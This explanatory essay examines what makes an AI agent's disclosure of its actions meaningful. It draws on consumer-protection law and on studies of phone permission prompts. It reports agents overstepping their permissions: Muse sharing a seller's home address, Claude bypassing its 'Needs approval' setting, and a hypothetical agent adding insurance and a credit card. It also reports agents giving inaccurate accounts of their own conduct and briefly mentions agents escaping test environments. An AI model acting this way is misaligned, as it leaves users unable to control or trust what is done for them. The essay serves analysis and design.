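# How an AI Agent's Disclosure of Its Actions Becomes Meaningful

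## How agents disclose their actions, and where disclosure fails

An AI agent is a computer program that takes actions for a person, such as sending email, buying things, editing files or booking a table, while an ordinary chatbot only answers in text. Both run on a language model, which produces text in response to text, but an agent also has software that gives the model a set of tools (a browser, an inbox, a payment form). This software carries out each tool call the model writes and returns the result, and the model then writes the next call. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, describes agents as running in a loop, which allows them to take steps even when the user isn't looking.

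Researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products. To be included, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through several steps of its own (in practice at least three tool calls), change something outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across different tasks. Disclosure matters because an agent that meets these requirements takes steps its user doesn't direct. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight, instead of booking it by hand, learns of those steps only through what the product shows.

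Disclosure here means anything that makes information about an agent's action available to its user, from a line in a log to a message that stops the task. A notice is a disclosure that the product shows users without their having to look for it. Writing about AI also uses "disclosure" for information that doesn't tell users what an agent has done. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* uses the word for what developers publish about the safety of their agents. It can also mean telling outsiders that they are dealing with an AI, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented default on that for 21 of the 30 agents.

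### Five forms of disclosure

| Form | Who writes it | When the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission granted in advance | The developer, as a fixed set of options | Before the task, sometimes long before the action it covers |
| Approval prompt | The software around the agent, sometimes with wording from the model | Just before the action, which waits for an answer |
| Live display | The software, which relays the screen or the tool calls; the model writes any commentary | During the task, if the user is watching |
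| Self-report | The model | Usually at the end of the task |
| Action log | The software around the agent | Afterwards, if the user opens it |

Permissions granted in advance work much as they do for phone apps. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot, for example, offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". A product can also combine advance permission with approval for each action. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, lets a user connect a shop once, in advance, but still needs approval for each purchase, even when the user has saved a payment method.

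An approval prompt pauses the task until the user allows or denies the action. Products differ in what triggers one. In the agent index, tools for software developers require approval before they edit files or run commands, while several browser agents require it only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. A prompt may also give the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes prompts that show a command but not its effect on the files.

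Sometimes an agent acts without prompting the user. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. It accessed Gmail freely, although the ordinary chat mode needed permission to do so. Staufer and colleagues, who worked from public information and did not test the agents' behaviour, had recorded that ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive operations like checkout. These findings can both be right, since the approval requirement may cover purchases but not opening a mailbox. But a user who had read about the checkout rule could easily have expected a prompt before the agent went into their email.

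A live display shows the work as it happens. Muse has a built-in browser that the user can see, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports, and five of the 30 agents in the index offer a "watch mode" for critical actions. One weakness is that people use agents so they don't have to watch. Another is that agents can work too fast to follow. They may take hundreds of actions, run some of them in parallel, or finish a step in a fraction of a second, as Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues note in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024). Users who do watch can't always step in. Staufer and colleagues name two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, that leave the user no way to take part once the task is running.

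The self-report is the agent's own account of what it did, usually its final message. The model writes it like everything else, by producing likely text, which doesn't guarantee that the report matches the tool calls. The report may also leave out most of what happened.

The action log does not have that problem, because the surrounding software records each tool call as it carries it out. Users seem to want one. Among the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 57.9% asked for persistent information or audit logs, though they are probably keener on logs than most users. Ten of the 30 indexed agents show detailed traces of their actions, and six show only a summary of the model's reasoning. For many of the agents sold to businesses, it is unclear from the public documents whether anyone can monitor a single run. Even with a complete log, reviewers can miss a harmful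 result that comes from several harmless-looking steps unless they reconstruct the sequence, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes.

### Four conditions

A product can offer all five forms and still leave its user in the dark. A disclosure is meaningful when the user notices it, understands it, gets it in time to do something about the action, and can rely on it being true. These are separate conditions, and a disclosure can satisfy any three of them and fail on the fourth. (Strictly speaking, nobody understands a notice they never saw. The question in that case is whether they would have understood it had they read it.)

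Bansal and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that manages someone's social media accounts and sends an update about every draft, schedule change and trend in the statistics. When the agent moves a post to a new time, the user misses the update among the dozens sent that day. The new time coincides with a sensitive event in the user's industry, so the post looks tone-deaf and there is a backlash. The update was accurate, concerned something as simple as a date, and came while the user could still have moved the post back.

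In September 2026, a user did not understand what he had allowed his AI agent to do. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays The Guardian's account of the case. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, put Muse in charge of selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and entered his address as the pickup location. When he asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, it offered "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and he chose "Allow Always". Muse then agreed on a price with a buyer and gave the buyer Robb's address. When the buyer arrived and texted, the reply from Robb's account was "yep I'm here!" Robb was out and did not know about the agreement, the shared address or the reply.

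Robb noticed the permission before Muse sent any messages. Its label was accurate, since Muse did keep answering without asking again. But he had picked the option "thinking it would still send approvals to accept offers". He learned that the permission covered a reply template with his address in it only when he later went through the activity with Meta, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). A Meta executive said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". If so, the control worked as designed and Robb misunderstood what he was agreeing to. Robb says Meta told him it would make the prompt clearer.

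When Robb asked Muse about the incident, it replied that it had "incorrectly" treated the pickup location and the approval of automatic replies as permission to give out the address, and had never asked for consent. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's finding that the standing permission allowed the replies. An agent's explanation of its own conduct is more text from the model, and it does little to settle a dispute like this one.

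A disclosure can fail because it comes too late. In another hypothetical case from Bansal and colleagues, an agent that manages storage space on a server deletes, without warning, files that nobody has opened for a while, including project documents the user had meant to review first. If the agent had sent a correct and readable list of every deleted file straight afterwards, the user would have seen it, understood it and had no reason to doubt it. But the documents would still be gone, perhaps for good.

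A disclosure must also be true, and the Claude settings described above show how one can be false. Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval", a label that is hard to overlook or misread and that the user sees before the agent acts. Claude nevertheless created an email draft without asking them. A record in the browser's console, where few users would look, marked the request as requiring no approval. When they asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. They concluded that a language model sometimes reviews and approves actions under this setting without notifying the user, and they found no way to turn that off except by revoking access to the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, but the label was still false. They tested the product in May and June 2026, so it may behave differently now, and they had no access to its internal workings.

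Improving a disclosure on one condition can make it worse on another. If the agent asks before every action, the user always hears in time but soon stops reading the prompts. Asking rarely makes each prompt stand out but lets more actions happen without one. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to either prompt frequently or use an automatic reviewer that decides for the user and shows little of how it decides. Bansal and colleagues list choosing the right level of detail among the unsolved problems that affect all communication between people and agents. The examples of the deleted files and the missed update show that a disclosure can give too much detail or too little.

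### The flight-booking case

The following case is invented, and it will serve as the running example from here on. A user asks an agent to book a flight for under $400. The agent works for a while and then reports: "Your flight is booked." The action log holds 40 actions. Most are steps of the search, such as loading pages and comparing fares. Six are not:

- The agent bought a ticket for $380.
- It added insurance that renews every year.
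- It gave the airline the user's passport number.
- It opened a credit card account to get a discount.
- It deleted an entry from the user's calendar.
- It accepted a site's cookies.

In 2024, Bansal and colleagues asked what should happen if an agent booking a flight also signs its user up for a new credit card to get a better deal. They used this example to raise the question of how users can keep track of side effects, meaning changes an agent makes on the way to its goal. In their view, the agent has to tell the user about side effects that may matter to them, particularly those that are surprising or violate social norms.

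The message "Your flight is booked" adequately reports the ticket purchase. It is true, the user will read and understand it, and the price is within the limit. But it doesn't mention the credit card, which appears only in one line of a 40-line log. That line is accurate, and a user who found it might still be able to close the account, but the message gives no reason to look. Although every word of the message is correct, a user who takes it as a complete report will believe that the agent only bought a ticket.

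Disclosure of the other actions would fail in different ways. Even a prominent message one second after the agent shared the passport number would come too late, because the airline would already have it. The deleted calendar entry matters a great deal if it was a medical appointment and the user finds out the day after, but hardly at all if it was a reminder from last month. The user might not notice the insurance for a year, until the renewal charge arrives. Many users would probably rather not hear about the cookies.

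## Legal tests for a conspicuous notice, applied to agents

In the flight-booking case, the renewing insurance appears on one line of a 40-line log. Regulators and judges have dealt for decades with businesses that put information where few customers will see it, usually by requiring a "conspicuous" notice. The laws that require one differ in wording, and most concern advertisements, contract terms or personal data, but together they divide conspicuousness into parts that a designer can check one by one.

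### What the FTC expects of advertisers

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. Leaving a fact out of an advertisement can be deceptive if the omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and the fact is material, meaning important to their decision. If an ad would mislead people without extra information, the advertiser must disclose that information "clearly and conspicuously". The FTC's *How to Make Effective Disclosures in Digital Advertising* (2013), staff guidance known as ".com Disclosures", explains how to do that online. FTC staff judge a disclosure by how consumers perceive and understand it, so an advertiser can follow all the layout advice and still not disclose adequately.

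FTC staff assume that people don't read whole web pages. They want the disclosure next to the claim it qualifies and on the same screen, because people who see the two together are more likely to connect them. One of their mock ads is for a home-monitoring camera with a monthly fee. The fee appears in a different column from the camera's price, so someone on a phone would probably zoom in on the price column and might never scroll across to the fee.

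A disclosure is more likely to be effective if it is at least as large as the claim it relates to and its colour contrasts with the background. A disclosure in the middle of a long paragraph about other things "will not be effective", and FTC staff think it highly unlikely that people read disclosures in terms of use. Clicking "agree" doesn't make such a disclosure adequate. Moving images, links and even the "add to cart" button can distract people from an otherwise adequate disclosure.

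Advertisers may have to repeat a disclosure because people reach a page by different routes, but they shouldn't repeat it so often that people start to ignore it. Text in a video has to stay on screen long enough to read, and a spoken disclosure needs a suitable volume and pace. The wording should be plain, without legal or technical terms. An icon or abbreviation isn't enough if a significant minority of consumers don't know what it means.

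Under the guidance, an advertiser may put complicated details behind a link, but the link's label has to tell people what they will find and why it matters. "Service plan required. Get service plan prices" does this, while "details" or "more information" probably doesn't. If there is a significant extra fee that buyers wouldn't expect, the advertiser should say that it exists right beside the price, not behind a link. Buyers must also see the disclosure before they commit to paying, for example before they press "add to shopping cart".

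FTC staff also describe a situation much like the insurance. A seller offers one product together with a trial of another on "negative option" terms, meaning that charges continue unless the customer cancels. Buyers can miss even a fairly prominent notice about the trial because they are thinking about the product they came for. The staff suggest asking buyers a question they have to answer early in the process, with no answer selected in advance. If an advertiser can't make a necessary disclosure clear, the staff advise changing the claim or not running the ad.

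In 2014 the FTC sent warning letters to more than 60 companies, including 20 of the 100 biggest US advertisers, about fine print and similar problems. In a blog post on the campaign, the FTC summarized its advice as the "4Ps": prominence (people can read it easily), presentation (they can understand the wording), placement (it is where they are likely to look) and proximity (it is close to the claim). The agency declined to name a minimum type size, saying that "clear and conspicuous" is "a performance standard, not a font size". The 4Ps don't cover timing, so a designer who relied on them alone could approve a readable message about a purchase that the agent had already made.

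The FTC adopted stricter wording in 2023, when it updated its Endorsement Guides, which cover reviews and paid recommendations. *The FTC's Unavoidable Clear and Conspicuous Standard*, a post on the consumer law blog of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes the definition. A disclosure must be "difficult to miss" and "easily understandable by ordinary consumers", and on interactive media such as websites it "should be unavoidable". The 2013 guidance had listed unavoidability as one factor among several. In the update, the Commission explained that a disclosure isn't unavoidable if people can avoid seeing it by not clicking a link.

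The Guides apply only to endorsements, but the post's author argues that the same reasoning should cover any electronic disclosure that must be clear and conspicuous. The author also asks whether a disclosure would still count as easily understandable if a third of the people who see it don't understand it. This is hard to tell because the definition doesn't set a minimum percentage.

### What courts expect of contract terms

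Courts also consider conspicuousness when a business wants to hold a customer to a term the customer never noticed. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model law on commercial transactions that US states have enacted with some variations. It defines a term as conspicuous if a reasonable person "ought to have noticed it", given how it looks on the page or screen. Sellers have to meet this standard when they disclaim certain warranties in writing, for example. The long-standing definition gives examples, such as a heading in capitals or text in a contrasting colour. A 2022 revision, which each state can choose whether to adopt, drops the examples and requires courts to consider all the circumstances.

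The UCC definition is narrower than the FTC's standard because it covers only whether a person should have noticed the term, not whether they would have understood it. A warning in large red type could meet the UCC definition even if most readers couldn't understand it.

Appeals courts apply a similar idea to website terms. *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) concerned websites that offered rewards such as gift cards in exchange for contact details. Tiny grey type near a large green "continue" button stated that the visitor agreed to terms that included mandatory arbitration. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that terms bind someone who has no actual knowledge of them only if the site gives reasonably conspicuous notice and the person does something, such as click a button, that unambiguously shows agreement.

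The websites failed both tests. The notice was too small, the rest of the page drew attention away from it, and the links to the terms were the same grey as the text around them. The pages also had no statement that pressing "continue" would count as agreeing.

The same court considered agreement again in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a dispute over charges for a fitness subscription. Under the notice on one sign-up screen, customers agreed to the terms by "signing up", but the button was labeled "Continue". The majority found no unambiguous agreement on any of the screens, although one judge dissented. By that reasoning, a user who presses "Continue" on an agent's approval prompt hasn't clearly agreed to insurance. A button labeled "Buy flight and insurance" would make the agreement much clearer.

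### European standards

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations tell people about how their personal data is used. Article 12 requires this information to be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". In the flight-booking case, this applies most directly to the passport number. "Easily accessible" is a weaker requirement than "unavoidable". European data protection authorities accept layered notices, which give the main points first and link clearly to the rest.

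Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and sets further duties for deepfakes and other artificial content. Article 50(5) requires companies to give this information in a "clear and distinguishable manner", no later than the first interaction or exposure, and in a form that meets accessibility rules.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would have delayed only one Article 50 duty, the marking of AI-generated content in machine-readable form, and only for systems already on the market. A company that relies on these dates should check them against the latest version of the Act.

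### A checklist for an agent's notice

The standards overlap a good deal when turned into questions about a notice from an agent.

| Question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Does the user see it before the agent commits them to paying? | FTC guidance |
| Does the user see it without clicking a link, and preferably without scrolling? | Endorsement Guides; FTC guidance |
| Is it next to the statement that it changes or adds to? | FTC guidance; 4Ps |
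| Does it stand out from the text around it? | FTC guidance; UCC; *Berman*; AI Act |
| Is the rest of the screen free of things that draw attention away from it? | FTC guidance; *Berman* |
| If it concerns something other than the task, does the user have to answer a question about it? | FTC guidance |
| Would an ordinary user understand the words? | Endorsement Guides; FTC guidance; GDPR |
| Is it short? | GDPR |
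| Does it stay on screen long enough to read? | FTC guidance |
| Does it appear on every route the user might take, without becoming so frequent that people ignore it? | FTC guidance |
| Does the button name what the user is agreeing to? | *Berman*; *Chabolla* |

No single law includes all of these tests. A notice that passes them all is likely to be easy to see and read, but it could still be false or about the wrong action.

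### Three places for the insurance

Suppose a designer is deciding where to tell the user about the insurance, and is considering three places:

- The linked log. Under the message about the flight is a link with the label "Details". It opens the action log, where one of the 40 lines records the insurance.
- The end of the summary. The message has five paragraphs about the airlines, fares and departure times that the agent compared. The last sentence mentions the insurance and that it renews.
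- The line beside the price. Directly under "Flight: $380", in type of the same size, a separate line gives the price of the insurance and the words "renews every year until you cancel".

We assume for now that each notice appears before the agent pays. None of these tests formally governs such a notice, so we apply their wording by analogy in the verdicts below.

| Test | Linked log | End of the summary | Line beside the price |
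|---|---|---|---|
| FTC guidance, 2013 | Fails: a cost behind a vague link | Fails: hidden in text about other things | Passes |
| Endorsement Guides, 2023 | Fails: the user can avoid it | Probably fails: too easy to miss | Passes |
| UCC | Fails | Probably fails, unless the type sets it apart | Probably passes |
| *Berman* | Fails | Probably fails | Passes on notice; agreement depends on the button |
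| GDPR Article 12 | Fails: easy to open, hard to understand | Doubtful: plain but not concise | Passes |
| AI Act Article 50(5) | Fails | Probably fails: not distinguishable | Passes |

The linked log would work better with a label such as "Yearly travel insurance added. See price and terms", because the user would learn the main fact without clicking. But the label itself would then be serving as the notice, and the price would still be behind the link, where FTC staff don't want it.

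Putting the disclosure at the end of the summary is probably the most tempting of the three mistakes. The sentence is true, in plain English, and part of the message, so a company could point to it in a dispute. But a user who stops reading after checking the departure time will miss it, especially on a phone, where the last paragraph may be off the screen. Putting the same sentence at the top, under its own heading, would make it more likely to pass each test in the table.

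The line beside the price does best, and it also lets the user add the two prices and check whether the total is still under $400. Its one weakness, which the FTC's advice on trial offers brings out, is that a user thinking about the flight they asked for may approve the whole screen without taking in the second line. A separate yes-or-no question about the insurance, with neither answer preselected, would fix that.

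In the actual case, however, the agent bought the insurance before it sent its message. All three notices would therefore fail the FTC's requirement to inform people before they pay. They would also fail the *Berman* requirement of agreement, because nobody can consent to a purchase through a message that arrives after it. The line beside the price would still be the most useful, since the user could try to cancel that day.

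### Where the analogy strains

These rules mostly govern what sellers claim and which terms bind their customers. An agent that reports on its work is describing its own conduct to the person it serves, not selling something. In the flight-booking case, the closest thing to an advertising claim is "Your flight is booked", which also implies that nothing else happened that the user needs to know about. FTC staff count implied claims because they look at the overall impression an ad leaves. But a shopper who doubts an ad can look for reviews or compare other shops, while the agent's user has little to check the message against except the log. The duty of human agents, such as brokers, to keep their clients informed fits this relationship better, although it concerns what to report more than how to display it.

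The conspicuousness tests also depend on knowing which facts need disclosing. An advertiser usually knows these facts, such as a fee or a renewal term, and only has to display them well. If the flight-booking agent listed each of its 40 actions on a separate line in large type, every line would be easy to read, but the insurance would be as hard to find as it was in the log.

Another difference is that the agent, rather than the user, reads the seller's own notice. The website that sold the insurance may have shown the renewal terms in bold type next to the price and asked for a separate click. Because the agent processed that page and made the click, the seller can have followed every disclosure rule without the user ever seeing the terms.

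Four UK regulators identified a related problem in a paper published in March 2026. Digital Watch's summary of it, *The future of agentic AI*, describes "action bundling", in which an agent merges steps that would otherwise be separate decisions for the consumer. For example, a single instruction to an agent may result in a flight, insurance and a credit card, which someone booking by hand would decide on one at a time.

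An advertiser can also write a disclosure once and check it before anyone sees it. A language model writes a new message for every task, and no one at the company reads it before the user does. Companies can regain some of that control by having software insert the most important notices instead of the model, such as a fixed line whenever the agent makes a payment.

Some of the FTC's principles carry over well. A disclosure can't fix a false claim, so if an agent writes "I only booked your flight" when it also bought insurance, it has to change that sentence, even if it mentions the insurance further down. Advertisers must have evidence for their claims, and the obvious evidence for an agent's report is the action log. The FTC also advises against running an ad that can't carry a clear disclosure. Similarly, an agent that works through a smart speaker and has no good way to present renewal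 terms aloud could wait to buy the insurance until the user is at a screen.

### How regulators apply existing law to agents

A duty to reveal that someone is dealing with an AI is different from a duty to reveal what the AI did. In the case of Matt Robb, whose agent gave his home address to a buyer, the two duties would have protected different people. The buyer could have learned from a label on the messages that an AI was writing them. The label would not have helped Robb, who knew he was using an AI but didn't know it had arranged a pickup.

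Article 50 of the AI Act and much of *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) deal with the buyer's problem. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer protection regulator, published this guidance in March for businesses that use agents to deal with customers, for instance to answer queries or process refunds. It says businesses should tell customers about the AI if knowing might affect the customers' decisions. Businesses are as responsible for what an agent does as for what an employee does, and breaking consumer law can cost them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The guidance itself isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the CMA was still referring businesses to it in November.

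One example in the guidance goes some way towards a duty to report actions. A price comparison service uses an agent to find customers the cheapest deals. The CMA wants the service to disclose "clearly and prominently" how much of the market the agent looked at, which data it searched and any limits on the results, and to be open about its ranking method and its links with suppliers. But the agent in this example only searches, and the customer still makes the purchase.

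None of the laws and statements covered here sets a standard for how an agent must report its completed actions to its own user. The law firm CMS's *AI shopping agents* calls whether and how UK consumer law applies to such agents "uncertain and untested". Four UK regulators cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), outlines how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which act for an individual. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what its members expect of companies that bring such agents to market.

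The CMA (2026) came closest to stating a duty towards the agent's own user. In a statement on 24 November, the day Meta launched Muse in the UK, it wrote that people using an agent need "the right information at the right time" to make informed decisions about how they use it. It said they should also be able to control the agent easily and know how their choices will affect its actions. When Robb chose "Allow Always", he didn't know how that choice would affect the agent's actions.

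Most of the statement concerns the access and autonomy that a user is about to grant. It doesn't specify what an agent should report after it acts, how soon or how prominently. It does contain a general rule that what consumers learn about a product while using it must be clear and must not mislead or "omit key information". The CMA might be able to apply that rule to a message like "Your flight is booked", but the statement gives no such example.

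The FCA regulates financial services, and its rules could apply to the flight-booking agent if the user lived in the UK. The agent opened a credit card account, and *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists credit broking among the activities for which a technology company may need authorisation. Albu reports that the FCA published its expectations in late November and wants AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models produce. Financial firms that receive instructions from a customer's agent should work out what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Regulated firms must also follow the existing Consumer Duty rules, which require them to give customers the information they need.

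Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that the duty requires firms offering agents to establish how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have handed over. The FCA's separate advice to consumers describes several ways to grant that authority, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within preset limits. At the end of the month, the regulator added examples of good and poor practice and stressed that agents need clear limits (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026). These measures mostly concern what the user agrees to before the agent acts. A customer who set limits in advance would still depend on the product to find out what the agent had done within them.

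US FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has argued that existing consumer protection law covers agents and that it isn't time for new laws. At an event in September 2026, he compared agents to tools and rejected the idea that a company can blame its agent for what the agent did. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's opinion column for the privacy association IAPP, reports these remarks and an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluation group METR. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents and cases where agents got out of their test environments.

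Ferguson also remarked that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan reads this as a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and what limits applied. This is one commentator's interpretation, and the FTC hasn't issued it as a rule. Even if the interpretation is right, the logs would be for investigators. The 40-line log in the flight-booking case might well satisfy an investigator, who has a reason to read every line.

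## What phone users saw and understood of permission requests

Since 2011, researchers have studied what people notice and understand when a phone asks them to grant an app permission. Like the permission a user grants an agent in advance, an app permission gives software lasting access to something private or costly, such as the contact list or the ability to send text messages.

### Android's install-time lists

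Until 2015, Android showed users an app's permissions in a list before installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports that after pressing "Download" in the Android Market, the user reached a final page with the permissions the app requested. Each entry had a category in large type, such as "Phone calls", and a label in smaller type, such as "Read phone state and identity". Tapping an entry opened a longer explanation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation, but couldn't refuse individual permissions.

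As a formal disclosure, this was quite good. The list appeared before every installation, when the user hadn't yet committed to anything. The system also enforced it, so an app without the permission to send text messages couldn't send any. The list largely met the previous section's legal checklist on timing and placement, but less so on wording. It was also incomplete. Felt and colleagues found during their work that any app could view and edit the photo library without requesting a permission.

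### Who looked and who understood

Felt and colleagues ran two studies in the autumn of 2011 to test whether the permissions list informed users. They recruited 308 Android users for an online survey through advertisements inside apps, and they observed and interviewed 25 more in a coffee shop for what they call a laboratory study. The 25 believed the study was about how people choose apps. Each used their own phone to find and install a coupon app while thinking aloud. After they passed the permissions page, a researcher asked them what had been on it.

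In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory study, 4 of 24 people (17%) looked, not counting one participant who was excluded for never having installed an app without help. Another ten knew the page listed permissions but didn't look this time. The remaining ten (42%) didn't know the permissions were there. With so few people, the true share of lookers could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, so the close match with the survey is partly luck. Still, only a minority looked in both studies.

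Three of the ten people who knew about the permission list said they used to read it but had stopped. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about the location permission because so many apps asked for it. At the time, about 90% of apps came with permission warnings. Two of the people who had never paid attention thought the page was legal terms of use, which they had no interest in reading.

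To measure understanding, Felt and colleagues asked each survey respondent three questions from a set of eleven. Each question showed a permission as it appeared on the phone and asked what it let the app do. Respondents could tick any of four answers, or choose "none of these" or "I don't know". Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions (just under 3%) got them all right.

An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. Of all answers, 21% were correct, but 53% contained at least one right option. Many people could tell roughly what a permission was about but not how much it allowed. A permission to read text messages covered both sent and received ones, and none of 54 respondents gave the complete answer for it.

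The laboratory participants tried to explain the permissions of an app they already used. On average, they explained 39% of the permissions correctly, although Felt and colleagues had expected the familiar setting to help. Six of the 25 participants (24%) explained at least 70% correctly, which the researchers considered competent.

The researchers also asked whether that app could send text messages without the user's knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Of the 21 people whose apps had no permission to send texts, 11 thought the app could send them, and several of them pointed to another permission, such as internet access. One participant with some Android programming experience made the same mistake. Users can't rule out an action from a list of permissions unless they know that Android has a separate permission for it.

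In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions. In the laboratory study, where the researchers asked for details, five of the 25 participants (20%) could give them. Two of those five had explained the permissions very poorly, so people sometimes act on a warning they don't understand. Only two of the 25 paid attention to permissions, understood them fairly well and had ever cancelled an installation because of them.

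For *A Conundrum of Permissions* (2012), Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues asked 20 Android users in Pittsburgh and Seattle in the summer of 2011 to explain ten permissions as they would to a less technical friend. None understood all ten, and most just repeated the words on the screen. The permission "Read phone state and identity" gave apps access to a number that identifies the phone and that advertisers often used. One participant guessed that "identity" meant the phone company and added, "Hopefully not like who you are."

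The paper is inconsistent on whether people read the permission screens. According to the abstract, they generally did, but according to the conclusion, they largely ignored the screens and relied on reviews, ratings and word of mouth. Many participants reported reading or skimming the screens, but Felt and colleagues watched people install an app, which is better evidence than self-reports.

All 20 participants believed or hoped that somebody screened apps before they entered the Android Market. Some described checks for viruses, copyright violations and ease of use. No such screening existed at the time. People who think an expert has already approved an app have less reason to read its permissions. An agent's users could just as easily assume that its developer has blocked anything harmful.

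### Did runtime permissions help?

Apple introduced runtime permissions on the iPhone in 2012, and Android followed in 2015. Each request appears in a dialog while the app is in use and covers one group of related permissions. Users can refuse a request and keep the app, and they can change their answer later in the settings. The dialog is harder to overlook than a list because it stays on the screen until the user answers.

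*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded how people answered permission requests on their own phones. Its analysis covers 1,719 people in ten countries and regions who kept the researchers' app installed for 30 days. They refused 16.7% of about 36,000 requests. After nearly a third of the decisions, the app asked a few questions about the choice. An earlier thesis on the project, *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay between Users Behaviors, Expectations* (Cao, 2020), gives the number of participants as 1,780.

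People refused 26.9% of the requests they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had. Their most common reasons for refusing were that they could always grant the permission later, that they didn't use the feature, and that the app shouldn't need it. They usually agreed because they wanted a feature, thought the app wouldn't work otherwise, or trusted the developer. Few said they had just wanted the dialog to go away. Many people seem to check whether a request fits what they are doing. The link between expectation and refusal may be somewhat weaker than it looks, since people who had just refused a request might be more inclined to call it unexpected.

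Cao and colleagues measured people's decisions, which don't show whether they understood the requests. Someone might sensibly let a map app use their location without knowing that it can also do so in the background. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested understanding directly by showing 359 Android and iPhone users four permission dialogs each and asking what the app could do if the user agreed. Only 6.1% answered all four correctly. The questions differed from those of Felt and colleagues, so we can't compare the two percentages to tell whether understanding improved, but it clearly remained poor. The table gives examples from both studies.

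| Wording on the phone | What people got wrong | Share of respondents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Directly call phone numbers", under the heading "Services that cost you money" | Too broad: they thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card | 32% | Felt and colleagues |
| "Read SMS or MMS", under the heading "Your messages" | Too broad: they thought the app could read their email | 38% | Felt and colleagues |
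| Allow the app "to take pictures and record videos?" | Too broad: they thought the app could see existing pictures | 41% | Shen and colleagues |
| Allow the app "to access your contacts?" | Too narrow: they missed that the app could add contacts | 67% | Shen and colleagues |
| Allow the app "to make and manage phone calls?" | Too narrow: they missed that the app could read the phone's unique ID | 76% | Shen and colleagues |

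Felt and colleagues blame the large category headings for many of the overly broad readings. "Read contact data" stood under "Your personal information", and one participant concluded that the app could access his passwords. The runtime dialogs dropped the two layers of text but still grouped permissions. Android shows the same question about phone calls whether an app wants to make a call or read the phone's ID. About 80% of Android users understood the location permission completely, compared with 10% for the phone group, which covers at least five permissions. Shen and colleagues suspect that larger groups are harder to understand, but they had too few groups to establish this statistically.

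Misunderstanding may also affect what people agree to. Shen and colleagues showed 1,200 people permission requests from three invented apps and then tested whether they understood the requests. In five of six comparisons, people who understood a permission were less likely to allow it, and three of those differences were statistically significant.

Shen and colleagues also found a misunderstanding that closely resembles Matt Robb's about "Allow Always". Some older Android apps received all their permissions at installation, even on newer phones. The researchers showed 180 Android users the notice for such an app, and 38% wrongly believed that the app would ask again later. These people had a reasonable idea of how permissions usually worked, but the notice gave no clear sign that this app was different.

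On the iPhone, app developers add a sentence to the permission dialog to explain why they want access. More than half of the iPhone users in the survey didn't know the developer wrote it, and most of those users thought it came from Apple's system. An agent's approval prompt can create the same confusion if it mixes text from the surrounding software with text from the model. A user might think the software has checked the model's reason for an action.

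The survey by Shen and colleagues also found that most iPhone users understood one location setting. Since 2017, they have been able to let an app use their location always or only while they are using the app, and 83% knew that "Always allow" let the app read their location in the background. In a 2013 study, before the dialog offered this choice, only 17% of users knew that background apps had the same access as apps on the screen. The studies asked different people in different years, so the new option may not explain the whole gap, but it probably helped, because seeing "while in use" makes it fairly obvious what "always" adds. The old install-time list offered no such contrast, which is partly why people couldn't tell what an app was unable to do.

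### Apple's and Google's privacy labels

Apple added privacy labels to its App Store in December 2020. A label summarises what data an app collects and why, based on information from the developer. It appears on the app's store page, below the screenshots and reviews, and unlike a permission dialog, it requires no decision from the user.

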